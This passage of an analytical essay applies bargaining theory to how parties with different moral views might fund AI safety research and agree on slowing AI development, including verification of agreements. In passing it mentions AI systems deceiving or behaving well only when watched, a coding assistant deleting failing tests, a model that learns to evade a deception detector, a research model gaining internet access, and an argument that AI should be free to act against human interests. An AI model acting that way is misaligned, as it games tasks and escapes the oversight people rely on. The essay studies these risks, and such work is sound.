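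The parties could agree at the start to measure gains from the situation before anyone made a threat. The formula would then no longer reward threats, but the company could still end access. If it threatened to, the suffering-focused party would have to choose between accepting the package with faster capability, which is worth 3 to it, and refusing and perhaps losing 3. Giving in looks better if this is the only negotiation, but in a long relationship it teaches the company that threats work. A party that expects more negotiations should be more willing to refuse, especially when carrying out the threat would also hurt the company.

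### Those without a seat

Animals, future people and possible digital minds can't negotiate or reject a deal, so a bargaining rule gives weight to their interests only as far as one of the negotiators cares about them. In one of Tomasik's examples, a robotics company trains its robots with an effective algorithm that makes them suffer. Campaigners demand a ban, and legislators compromise by allowing the algorithm only when the company shows an ethics committee a clear need for it. The robots are better off than before, but they have no say in what counts as a need.

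Tomasik compares suffering in computer programs to pollution. People who want to prevent it could pay a company to use a slightly more expensive algorithm that doesn't cause suffering. This could be a good bargain for them, but it makes them pay to stop a harm they object to. If the law protected programs that can suffer from the start, the company would have to look for an alternative at its own expense.

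The parties could instead appoint a trustee to represent those who are absent. Suppose a trustee for digital minds joins the negotiations and gives every project the same score as the suffering-focused party does. Those scores then count twice in the product, and the Nash rule funds about 17% of faster capability instead of 43%, even though nobody's values or circumstances have changed. Each seat also carries a veto, so every party would have a reason to propose trustees who agreed with it.

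Weighting the trustees by the number of beings they represent would let trillions of possible future minds outweigh everyone alive. A trustee for future people would also have to decide whether bringing happy people into existence benefits them. The flourishing-focused and suffering-focused parties disagree about this, so they would have to settle part of their dispute before writing the trustee's instructions.

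The parties may find it easier to agree on limits before they bargain. For example, they could rule out research that deliberately creates systems likely to suffer, however much it would raise anyone's score. A limit protects absent beings even if the parties who care about them later lose influence, but only if someone can enforce it.

### One funder with several moral views

The same conflict can arise within a single person. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes Jane, who wants to give away her savings. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which she should help create more happy people, and anti-natalism, on which she should prevent births. Splitting her money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme would achieve nothing, as with Rebecca's and Christopher's opposed donations. Kaczmarek and colleagues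 imagine a representative for each view and ask what the two would agree on. They conclude that Jane should give all the money to malaria nets, which are valuable on both views.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the Nash rule to such cases. They raise each view's gain to the power of the person's *credence* in it, meaning how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and then multiply:

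(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂

Suppose a funder has 70% credence in a flourishing-focused view and 30% in a suffering-focused one. Each view values only its own project, in proportion to the money spent on it, and the default is worth nothing to either. The product is largest when the funder gives 70% of the budget to the first view's project and 30% to the other's. Dividing a view into two identical copies, each with half the credence, doesn't change this split. A negotiating group could likewise divide a party's weight between that party and a like-minded trustee, so that adding the trustee doesn't double the party's influence.

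A person's moral views can't leave a negotiation as separate parties can, so it isn't obvious what the default should be if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst available outcome for each view, a lottery in which one view decides everything, or doing nothing. Depending on the default, a view with 1% credence could determine the result if the view with 99% had far more to lose from a failure to agree.

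Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also show that the result depends on how many decisions the funder considers together. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. On utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. On common-sense morality, helping the homeless is slightly better, and killing the one is much worse. If she applies the Nash rule to each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and both views get an expected score of 0. If she applies it to both choices together, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, and both views score 9.

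A research funder who bargains over one grant at a time could miss similar gains. Considering all grants at once would be best, but no funder can plan them all in advance, and any smaller set, such as the grants in one year's budget, is somewhat arbitrary.

The main alternative is to weight each view's score by its credence and add up the results. This avoids Jenny's problem when the decisions are morally independent, but it can let an unlikely view determine the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. Because about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, she would still spend nearly all her time and money helping them under the weighted sum. Bargaining is more resistant to such results, though not immune. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of the weighted sum in the 2019 draft, but in the abstract of the published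 version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call it an open question which approach is better.

The case for the weighted sum is weaker when the parties are separate organisations. A single funder can decide how a point on one moral view compares with a point on another, and has no reason to lie about it. A charity and a company would have to negotiate this comparison, and each would gain by exaggerating how much its own points were worth.

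## When a slowdown can be agreed

Every bargaining rule assumes that the parties have time to bargain. If AI capabilities advance faster than anyone can study them, even a fair research package may come too late to matter. Some people therefore argue that gaining more time should itself be a shared priority.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on differential intellectual progress, Tomasik argues that a team in an AI race has to build whatever can win, even if the result is much worse than what the team would want and takes no account of anyone else. With more time, the teams could at least work out a compromise. He imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they reached the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have missed the centuries of moral and political learning that slower development gave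 our world.

Today's proposals would gain only months or years. Tomasik also admits that conditions could get worse in that time, for instance through a new cold war between the United States and China. Waiting also favours movements that are gaining supporters, so a movement that is losing them might prefer to settle matters now. The argument for a slowdown works best for parties who don't know which way opinion will move, or who fear an accident more than losing the debate.

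### What waiting can teach

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models part of the argument. A technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. In each period a company decides how far to scale it up, and can't scale it back down. People learn by doing, because greater scale reveals the technology's effects, and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. Scaling up risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays any benefits.

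Whether waiting is better than scaling up at once depends on what society would learn in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 60% chance of being beneficial, which would bring a gain of 10 a year, and a 40% chance of being harmful, which would bring a loss of 12 a year. Only the next two years matter. Scaling up at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 24 = 2.4. If society could find out by waiting a year whether the technology is beneficial, it would scale up only if it was, and the expected value would be 0.6 × 10 = 6. In that case, waiting is better whenever the chance of benefit is below about 71%. But if society learned nothing during the year, waiting would halve the expected value of scaling up, from 2.4 to 1.2.

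In the model, the company may know more than the regulator, and it accepts more risk than society would because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. An *adaptive speed limit* caps how far the company may scale in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. The regulator sets each period's cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the company might learn privately and however much it likes risk. If the company knows nothing extra, no policy can beat the regulator's own path. The harder step is showing that society does at least as well when the company knows more. Roughly, if a company that likes risk goes slower than the cap, it has found a reason for caution strong enough that society should accept it too. They also prove that, with a finite number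 of scale levels, this is the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator grounds to replace it partway through.

Waiting has a second benefit if safety research or new laws can make a harmful technology beneficial over time. The results still hold in that case, provided harm is no easier to mitigate at larger scales.

The model has one regulator with one standard of harm, and one company with no rivals. A party that gave twice as much weight to the harm in the numerical example would want to wait unless the chance of benefit was above 83%. So the parties could all endorse an adaptive limit and still disagree about where to set it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question to democratic deliberation. They also consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm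 and building them had taught people a lot.

A slowdown helps safety research less if researchers need more capable systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply to this objection in *Against racing to AGI* that faster development also leaves less time at each level of capability. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level, so they reach the next one having done less safety research. This is a good reason to slow down but a weaker reason to stop, because during a complete halt researchers would eventually learn all they could from existing systems.

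### Working out what one wants

People can also use the time to think about their own values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. Any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

London and Mohseni model reflection as dividing an option into more specific versions. They assume that a person's present valuation of the option equals the valuation they expect to have after reflection, and that the person is uncertain how the versions will compare. Reflection then has a positive expected value, because the person can choose the best version instead of accepting an average. For example, an option worth 5 might turn out to contain equally likely versions worth 3 and 7, and the person could then choose the version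 worth 7.

If each round of reflection causes the same loss and brings a smaller gain than the last, a person should keep reflecting until the next round's expected gain is smaller than the loss. If that is already true of the first round, they should act at once.

The results for two parties need more assumptions. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, both can expect to benefit if one of them refines an action. This assumes that the changes in their payoffs are independent and that they settle on the equilibrium that is best for them jointly, though rivals may settle on a worse one. The result also fails in games like chess, where the players' interests stay opposed however an action is refined.

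Suppose two parties are dividing a single resource by Nash's bargaining rule and discover that it has two parts, which they may value differently. Both gain in expectation from the discovery, and if each part has a constant value per unit, the joint benefit is largest when each party wants only the part the other doesn't. That is encouraging for moral opponents, but parties who want the resource for the same purpose will still want the same part after reflection. The theorem also assumes that parties want shares only for their own use, which isn't true of the suffering-focused party.

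### Who pays for delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower gains in AI capabilities. But it also gives a reason for speed. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Suppose AI above a certain level would save 10 million lives a year, so that reaching that level a year later would mean 10 million more deaths. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the delay would still reduce expected deaths if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.125 percentage points. The flourishing-focused party would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction, because it also counts the future that extinction would destroy. The suffering-focused party may care less about the number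 of deaths than about years of untreated pain, but delay would add to those years, so it also has a reason to avoid delay.

Patients would lose less if a slowdown left existing systems in use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that preserves access to today's safe applications. They concede that it would still mean giving up some beneficial capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

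Investors would not all lose equally from a slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was already leading the race when he proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares by telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A common pace could protect that lead, so a company in second place might reasonably ask for something in return for agreeing to it, even if its leaders shared all of Amodei's fears.

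A country that slows down alone risks losing its lead for little gain in safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues are more hopeful in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), because Chinese companies learn partly from American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. The six-month estimate may therefore be too low, although a Chinese company that relied less on imitation would slow down less.

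### When acceleration is already under way

So far, the running example has assumed that the parties could choose whether to fund faster general capability. Suppose instead that the company is already funding it with its own money. On the original scale, the default now scores −3 for the suffering-focused party, −4 for the flourishing-focused party and +8 for the company.

| Outcome | Suffering-focused party | Flourishing-focused party | Company |
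| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New default: the company accelerates | −3 | −4 | +8 |
| First three projects, no acceleration | +6 | +11 | +4 |
| First three projects, with acceleration | +3 | +7 | +12 |

Without acceleration, the company can get at most 5, from evaluation tools and biodefence. It will therefore refuse any package that stops acceleration unless someone pays it. The first three projects leave the company 4 short of its default. The other two parties gain 9 and 15 from them, so they have good reason to pay the company to agree.

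However, a payment of 4 probably wouldn't be enough. The company does better still if the three projects go ahead and it keeps accelerating, and the other parties also prefer that outcome to the default. To keep the price at 4, the other parties would have to threaten to abandon research they want themselves. If the company didn't believe the threat, it would ask for 8, the difference between 12 and 4.

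The Nash rule doesn't help them either. If the company gave up a fraction *s* of its acceleration, the product of the gains would be (6 + 3*s*)(11 + 4*s*)(4 − 8*s*). The company could give up nearly half and still gain from the deal, but the product is largest when it gives up nothing. Under the original default, the same rule funded only about 43% of acceleration. The result changed because the company now gets its way if talks fail, although everyone's values are the same as before.

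A government could change the default back. If the company expected a law to limit acceleration anyway, it would lose less by agreeing to stop, and the other parties would have less to compensate it for.

The parties could also consider the parts of acceleration separately, as the arborist and the baker did with the orange. Suppose using more computing power to serve customers accounts for (−1, −1, +5) of its scores, and training more capable models for (−2, −3, +3). If the company stopped only the training and the three projects went ahead, the parties would end up with +5, +10 and +9. All of them would be better off than under the default, without any payment. The company would still prefer to keep training, so the others would have to make stopping it a condition of the deal.

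*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a slowdown of roughly this kind. In its illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing power to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers.

### Slowing down together

Part of the company's +8 comes from not falling behind, so that score depends on what rivals do. The next table gives invented scores for one of two similar companies, and the other's scores mirror them.

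| | Rival slows down | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company slows down | 6 | 0 |
| Company accelerates | 11 | 8 |

If the company slows down alone, its score falls from 8 to 0. If both slow down, each falls only from 8 to 6, because neither loses customers to the other. Suppose each also gets 4 from the first three projects. Each then ends up with 10, which is more than the 8 it would get by accelerating without a deal, and nobody has to pay them. But each would do even better by secretly accelerating while the other kept its word, since it would get 11 from the lead and 4 from the projects.

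Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyse a similar game between countries racing to build artificial general intelligence. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because it raises the risk of losing control of AI and of preventive war. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. Rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter.

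They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is right, strictly speaking, but racing is still never the worse choice in their final table. A country gets 3 either way if the other holds back, but if the other races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case therefore depends on the further claim that restraint makes the other side less likely to race. They support this partly by arguing that when a country races, it convinces its rivals that they must race too.

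### What inspectors would have to establish

How quickly inspectors find a violation matters as well as whether they find it. Suppose the two companies sign a one-year agreement that collapses as soon as anyone discovers cheating. A cheater scores at a yearly rate of 15 until then and 8 afterwards, while an honest company scores 10 if its rival is honest too. Cheating therefore yields a higher score than honesty unless inspectors discover it within two sevenths of the year, about three and a half months.

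*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three things inspectors might need to establish under an agreement between states: where the AI chips are, that nobody is using the known chips for a forbidden training run, and that the model a country submits for testing is the one it uses.

Inspectors could start locating chips immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. A chip's response times to servers around the world could also show roughly where it is, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

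It is harder to show that nobody is training a forbidden model, because many small sites can work together as one large one. Data centre operators could declare what work their chips have done, and inspectors could re-run a sample of it at a site both countries trust. Inspectors could also restrict the flow of data in and out of each group of chips, so that the chips can still answer users' questions but can't take part efficiently in a large training run.

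For the third task, secure hardware could let both sides check that the right model is running without revealing its secrets. But even an authentic test may miss a dangerous property, because the science of evaluation is young. Scher and Thiergart thought verification was probably feasible with enough political will. Most of the methods they examined still needed years of development, but more physical access could often make up for missing technology.

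The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². It would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, because these let a smaller training run produce a more capable model. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect this research. This restriction may be the hardest to enforce, because researchers can think of new algorithms without using a data centre.

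A slowdown among companies also requires deciding which work to count. Dean and Larsen want each company to log the computing time and purpose of all its work. They think a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would prevent companies from relabelling that work as something else. But it would also restrict safety research, including the evaluation tools that every party in the running example wants. They prefer a narrower definition that still counts doubtful cases as capabilities work.

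Commercial secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from any of these checks. METR, an evaluation organisation, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. That concern is fair during a race, but the redactions mean that rivals have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic has also begun publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Better verification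 methods would help every party that wants a credible agreement, so they are a natural subject for joint research.

### Keeping a deal without a contract

Repeated dealing can partly replace enforcement. Suppose the two companies renew their agreement every quarter and discover any cheating at the end of the quarter. If the scores are points per quarter, a cheater gets 15 once and 8 in every later quarter, while an honest company keeps getting 10. Honesty gives the higher expected total if the chance of another such quarter is always above about 71%. A company that expected one quarter's lead to decide the whole contest would put that chance near zero, and would value the lead more than any reputation for honesty. Repeated dealing can remove the need for a court to punish cheating, but the companies still need inspections to detect it.

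*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes how agents can cooperate without communicating. If two agents reason in much the same way, each one's choice is evidence about what the other will choose, so an agent that decides to cooperate can expect the other to cooperate too. Oesterheld applies the idea to agents in distant parts of a vast universe who have different values but make decisions similarly.

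Let *r* be the chance that a rival makes the same choice as oneself. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's original prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3*r* and racing is worth 2*r* + 4(1 − *r*), so restraint is better if *r* is above 80%. With their final numbers, the threshold falls to 60%. Two AI laboratories whose leaders trained together and read the same evidence might come close to that threshold.

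Causal decision theory counts only what a choice brings about. It therefore rejects the argument that a company should hold back because its choice is correlated with its rival's, since one company's restraint doesn't make the other hold back. Even someone who accepts the argument has reason to be careful, because the leading company and the one in second place face different incentives, and a company that can see what its rival has done no longer has to infer it from its own choice. Correlation may encourage a first step, but it would be a poor basis for a long slowdown.

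### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In 2026, many developers publicly supported slowing down. According to Lifland and colleagues, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in late July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably that day.

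Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the companies. They argue that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, which would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026). They don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Fortune, 2026). If the plaintiffs are right, a company may legally slow down alone, and lose 8 in the two-company game, but may not agree with its competitor that both will slow down, which would make it lose only 2.

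Their concern is reasonable, because a cartel also consists of rivals who agree to offer customers less than competition would. In the game, joint restraint without the research package leaves both companies worse off, which suggests a motive other than profit. But if slowing down saved each company a huge amount on chips, joint restraint might raise both companies' profits while leaving customers worse off. A court, like a negotiator, can't see the companies' true payoffs.

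Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories, or at least to enable them. Altman said that safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the problem in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies work out which conversations are legally safe, but it wouldn't stop a private plaintiff from suing. Legislation would give firmer protection, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. Amodei (2026) set out principles for such a law in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include a speed limit to stop AI from fully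 taking over its own development.

OpenAI briefly slowed down alone. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the stronger containment the company has introduced since. A company would often want a short pause to fix its own security even if its rivals carried on, so these pauses are weak evidence that it would accept a year of falling behind.

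OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific proposal for common limits. He suggested that laboratories individually adopt the same limits, based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. They would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The proposal resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, except that each laboratory would police itself. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

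Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. Loss has a clear advantage over computing power, which has become a poor guide to capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated the amount. But loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A limit on loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, and then advance faster once they were allowed to cross the limit.

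## Which safety research each party has reason to support

If the parties gain time, they still have to decide which safety research to spend it on. Some of this research helps one party much more than another, and some could leave a party worse off.

### Making models follow intended goals

Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then adjust it towards the behaviour they want. Alignment researchers study whether this adjustment gives the model the goals its developers intended, and whether the model will keep those goals in situations that training didn't cover.

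The company gains from alignment research because a misaligned model is usually less useful. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug hasn't done what the customer paid for. The flourishing-focused party gains because a powerful system with the wrong goals could take control of the future. Both can support the research if it works and doesn't speed up AI too much.

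The suffering-focused party also has to ask whose goals the AI will follow. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, describes several ways a perfectly controlled AI could still cause suffering on a vast scale. Its makers might not care about unfamiliar minds, or might want to punish their enemies. They might give every living person a galaxy with no rules about what happens there, and a few of those people would be cruel. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in their flaws. (The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects on behalf of the AI: Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Safety and Alignment*, argues that systems with human-like capacities must be free to act against human interests.)

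These are reasons to care about which values an AI learns, but an uncontrolled AI could be just as bad. Gloor points out that it might run programs that suffer while they design its machines, simulate evolution in enough detail to create sentient animals, or go to war with other AIs.

### Near misses

Tomasik raises the more troubling possibility that partial success could be worse than complete failure. He calls an AI a *near miss* if its goals are close to the intended ones but differ disastrously. For example, developers might give an AI an accurate description of everything humanity values, but a sign error could make it minimise what it should maximise. Or they might ask for a universe full of happy creatures, and an AI with a slightly wrong concept of happiness might create vast numbers of depressed ones. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to aim at either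 outcome.

A harmless version of the first error occurred at OpenAI in 2019, when a bug reversed the reward for a language model it was training on human ratings. OpenAI had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else.

Tomasik suggests that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as alignment research advances. With no such research, an AI's goals would be far from human values, and with perfect research they would match. Nobody knows whether we are past the peak in risk. The numbers below are invented and assume that we are not.

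| Outcome | Units of suffering | Chance now | Chance after more alignment research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaligned AI | 10 | 60% | 40% |
| Near miss | 100 | 10% | 15% |
| Aligned AI | 1 | 30% | 45% |

The research raises the chance of an aligned AI from 30% to 45%, which the flourishing-focused party would welcome. But it also raises expected suffering from 16.3 units to 19.45. With these probabilities, the research increases expected suffering whenever a near miss contains more than 37 units of suffering.

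That threshold could easily be too high or too low. A near-miss AI might have absorbed enough human values to avoid creating the worst kinds of agony, while an unaligned one would have no such scruples. Developers can also guard against reversed signs, for example by having independent teams specify the goals separately. Today's models learn their values from many examples, so a complete reversal would probably show up in testing, as it did at OpenAI. A model that adopts a malicious persona only in rare circumstances would be harder to catch. There is also a possible benefit to count, since *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that superintelligent AI could help prevent such risks as well as cause them.

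Tomasik offers a simple calculation in which teaching an AI to oppose suffering backfires. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering, a chance of reversed goals just above one in a million is enough to outweigh the benefit. But he calls the calculation simplistic, has no settled view, and doesn't conclude that people should oppose alignment research. He thinks that people who worry about near misses will usually achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to increase or reduce the total amount of alignment research.

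### Making failures less bad

Gloor had already proposed similar "fail-safe" measures, which would limit the suffering an AI causes if its developers lose control of it. He argues that a utopian outcome requires the right people to build the AI, choose good values for it, succeed in programming them into it, and avoid many unexpected errors. Avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier, because many other outcomes would be acceptable.

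One such measure is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the AI fails certain safety criteria. Gloor also wants researchers to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first, and to concentrate on the types of AI whose failures would cause the most suffering. He singled out reinforcement learning because it might produce a system whose only goal is its own reward. Such a system could meet that goal with few resources, leaving plenty for simulations and other useful computations that might involve suffering. This argument is speculative, but reinforcement learning has become much more important since he made it.

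Suppose fail-safe measures halve the suffering in the table's near miss to 50 units. With both these measures and more alignment research, expected suffering would be 11.95 units, compared with 16.3 today. The suffering-focused party would do slightly better with the fail-safe measures alone (11.3), but it can accept both as a package. If the measures cut the suffering in a near miss to 30 units, the party would want more alignment research on its own merits, because adding it would reduce expected suffering from 9.3 to 8.95.

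The flourishing-focused party might worry that a backup goal would take over by mistake and turn a great future into a mediocre one. Gloor concedes that it would be hard to find criteria acceptable to people with different values. He also expects AI projects that take no interest in safety to be harder to persuade. A follow-up, *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, acknowledges that the approach was still mostly theoretical. Even so, fail-safe research is a good candidate for joint funding, since flourishing-focused people also want to avoid a universe full of suffering, and the main thing they would give up is researchers' time.

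### Safety research that improves the product

Gloor made all his proposals on the condition that they not speed up AI development. Training on human feedback shows how hard that condition can be to meet. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Alignment researchers helped develop the method to teach models goals that nobody can write down as a formula. It also made language models much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

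This is a *capability externality*, a gain in what AI systems can do that is a side effect of safety research. It makes companies more willing to fund the research and everyone else more hesitant to support it. Suppose the safety benefits of a new training method are worth +2 to the suffering-focused party, +3 to the flourishing-focused party and +1 to the company. The method also brings about a fraction *f* of the "faster general capability" project in the running example, so the parties' totals are 2 − 3*f*, 3 − 4*f* and 1 + 8*f*. The suffering-focused party no longer benefits overall once *f* reaches two thirds, and the flourishing-focused party no longer does once it reaches three quarters, while the company gains more as *f* increases. If the company chooses among safety methods, it will therefore tend to pick the ones that worry the other parties most.

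The others should count only the acceleration the research causes. If a rival would have found the same method three months later, the externality is three months of faster progress. That makes *f* very hard to estimate, even afterwards.

To distinguish safety progress from general progress, Ren, Basart and colleagues gave each model a single capability score based on its results on standard tests, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score (*Safetywashing*, 2024). Many followed it closely, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as an improvement in safety. They recommended that safety research aim at properties that don't simply improve as models become more capable. If commercial progress will deliver a property anyway, a charity has less reason to pay for research on it, even if the property is valuable, as truthfulness is.

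Researchers have since begun to report safety and capability separately. In August 2026 Anthropic described experiments in which AI agents, working as alignment researchers, looked for ways to reduce ten failures such as deception. Their best methods improved safety scores while preserving capability, and the best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. These results are encouraging, and they address a company's concern that safety will make its product worse, but a donor who fears acceleration also wants to know whether the methods make the product better.

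### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing by examining its internal activity. They might find a pattern that appears when a model is about to give an answer it represents as false, then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The flourishing-focused party hopes to catch a system that behaves well only while people are watching. The suffering-focused party hopes to find malicious personas before they act, and perhaps evidence about whether a model can suffer. The company wants to know why its product makes mistakes.

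All of this depends on researchers interpreting the patterns correctly. To detect deception, they must accurately attribute beliefs and intentions to a model, which is difficult. Training can also make a detector unreliable. If developers train a model until the detector stops flagging deception, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in ways the detector misses.

Even with a good detector, the parties would have to negotiate how sensitive to make it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 answers is deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of honest answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it would correctly flag 90 and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. The company has to investigate the alarms, so it may want a less sensitive detector. The other two parties bear more of the harm from missed deception, so they would accept many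 more false alarms.

Interpretability has drawbacks for the moral parties too. Engineers who understand a model better may find ways to make it more capable. And if AI systems could read each other's intentions, they would find threats as credible as promises, which is also a problem with binding commitments. Interpretability tools that only developers and inspectors can use are therefore safer for the suffering-focused party than tools that rival AI systems can use on each other.

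### Evaluations

All three parties in the running example support evaluations, and a test that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates why. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation received access to the model on 26 October, about three weeks before the release. With the separate filters for biological content switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a variant that refused every such request. OpenAI could strengthen a safeguard without a long delay, and everyone else got a safer model. The improvement was probably modest, because every variant with all safeguards on had already refused these requests.

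The benefit depends on somebody acting on the result. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the two models against a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards switched off. Both models broke in, although the network's designers had not deliberately planted any way in. Defenders can learn from this result what to prepare for, but it would also interest a buyer looking for a capable hacking tool. That is one reason governments may hesitate to share such work with rivals.

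Evaluations can also give false reassurance. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about AI benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). One familiar problem is that models can train on the test questions. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, kept a set of AI research tasks private to prevent this. But keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking their quality.

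The parties also want different tests. Companies and governments have strong reasons to test for biological and computer attacks, but few customers ask whether a model would threaten to torture digital minds. The suffering-focused party's +2 in the running example depends on the tests covering malicious personas.

### Preventing conflict between AI systems

Most evaluations examine one model at a time, but companies increasingly use AI agents in groups. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software development tasks. The groups met business goals better but followed ethical requirements less well.

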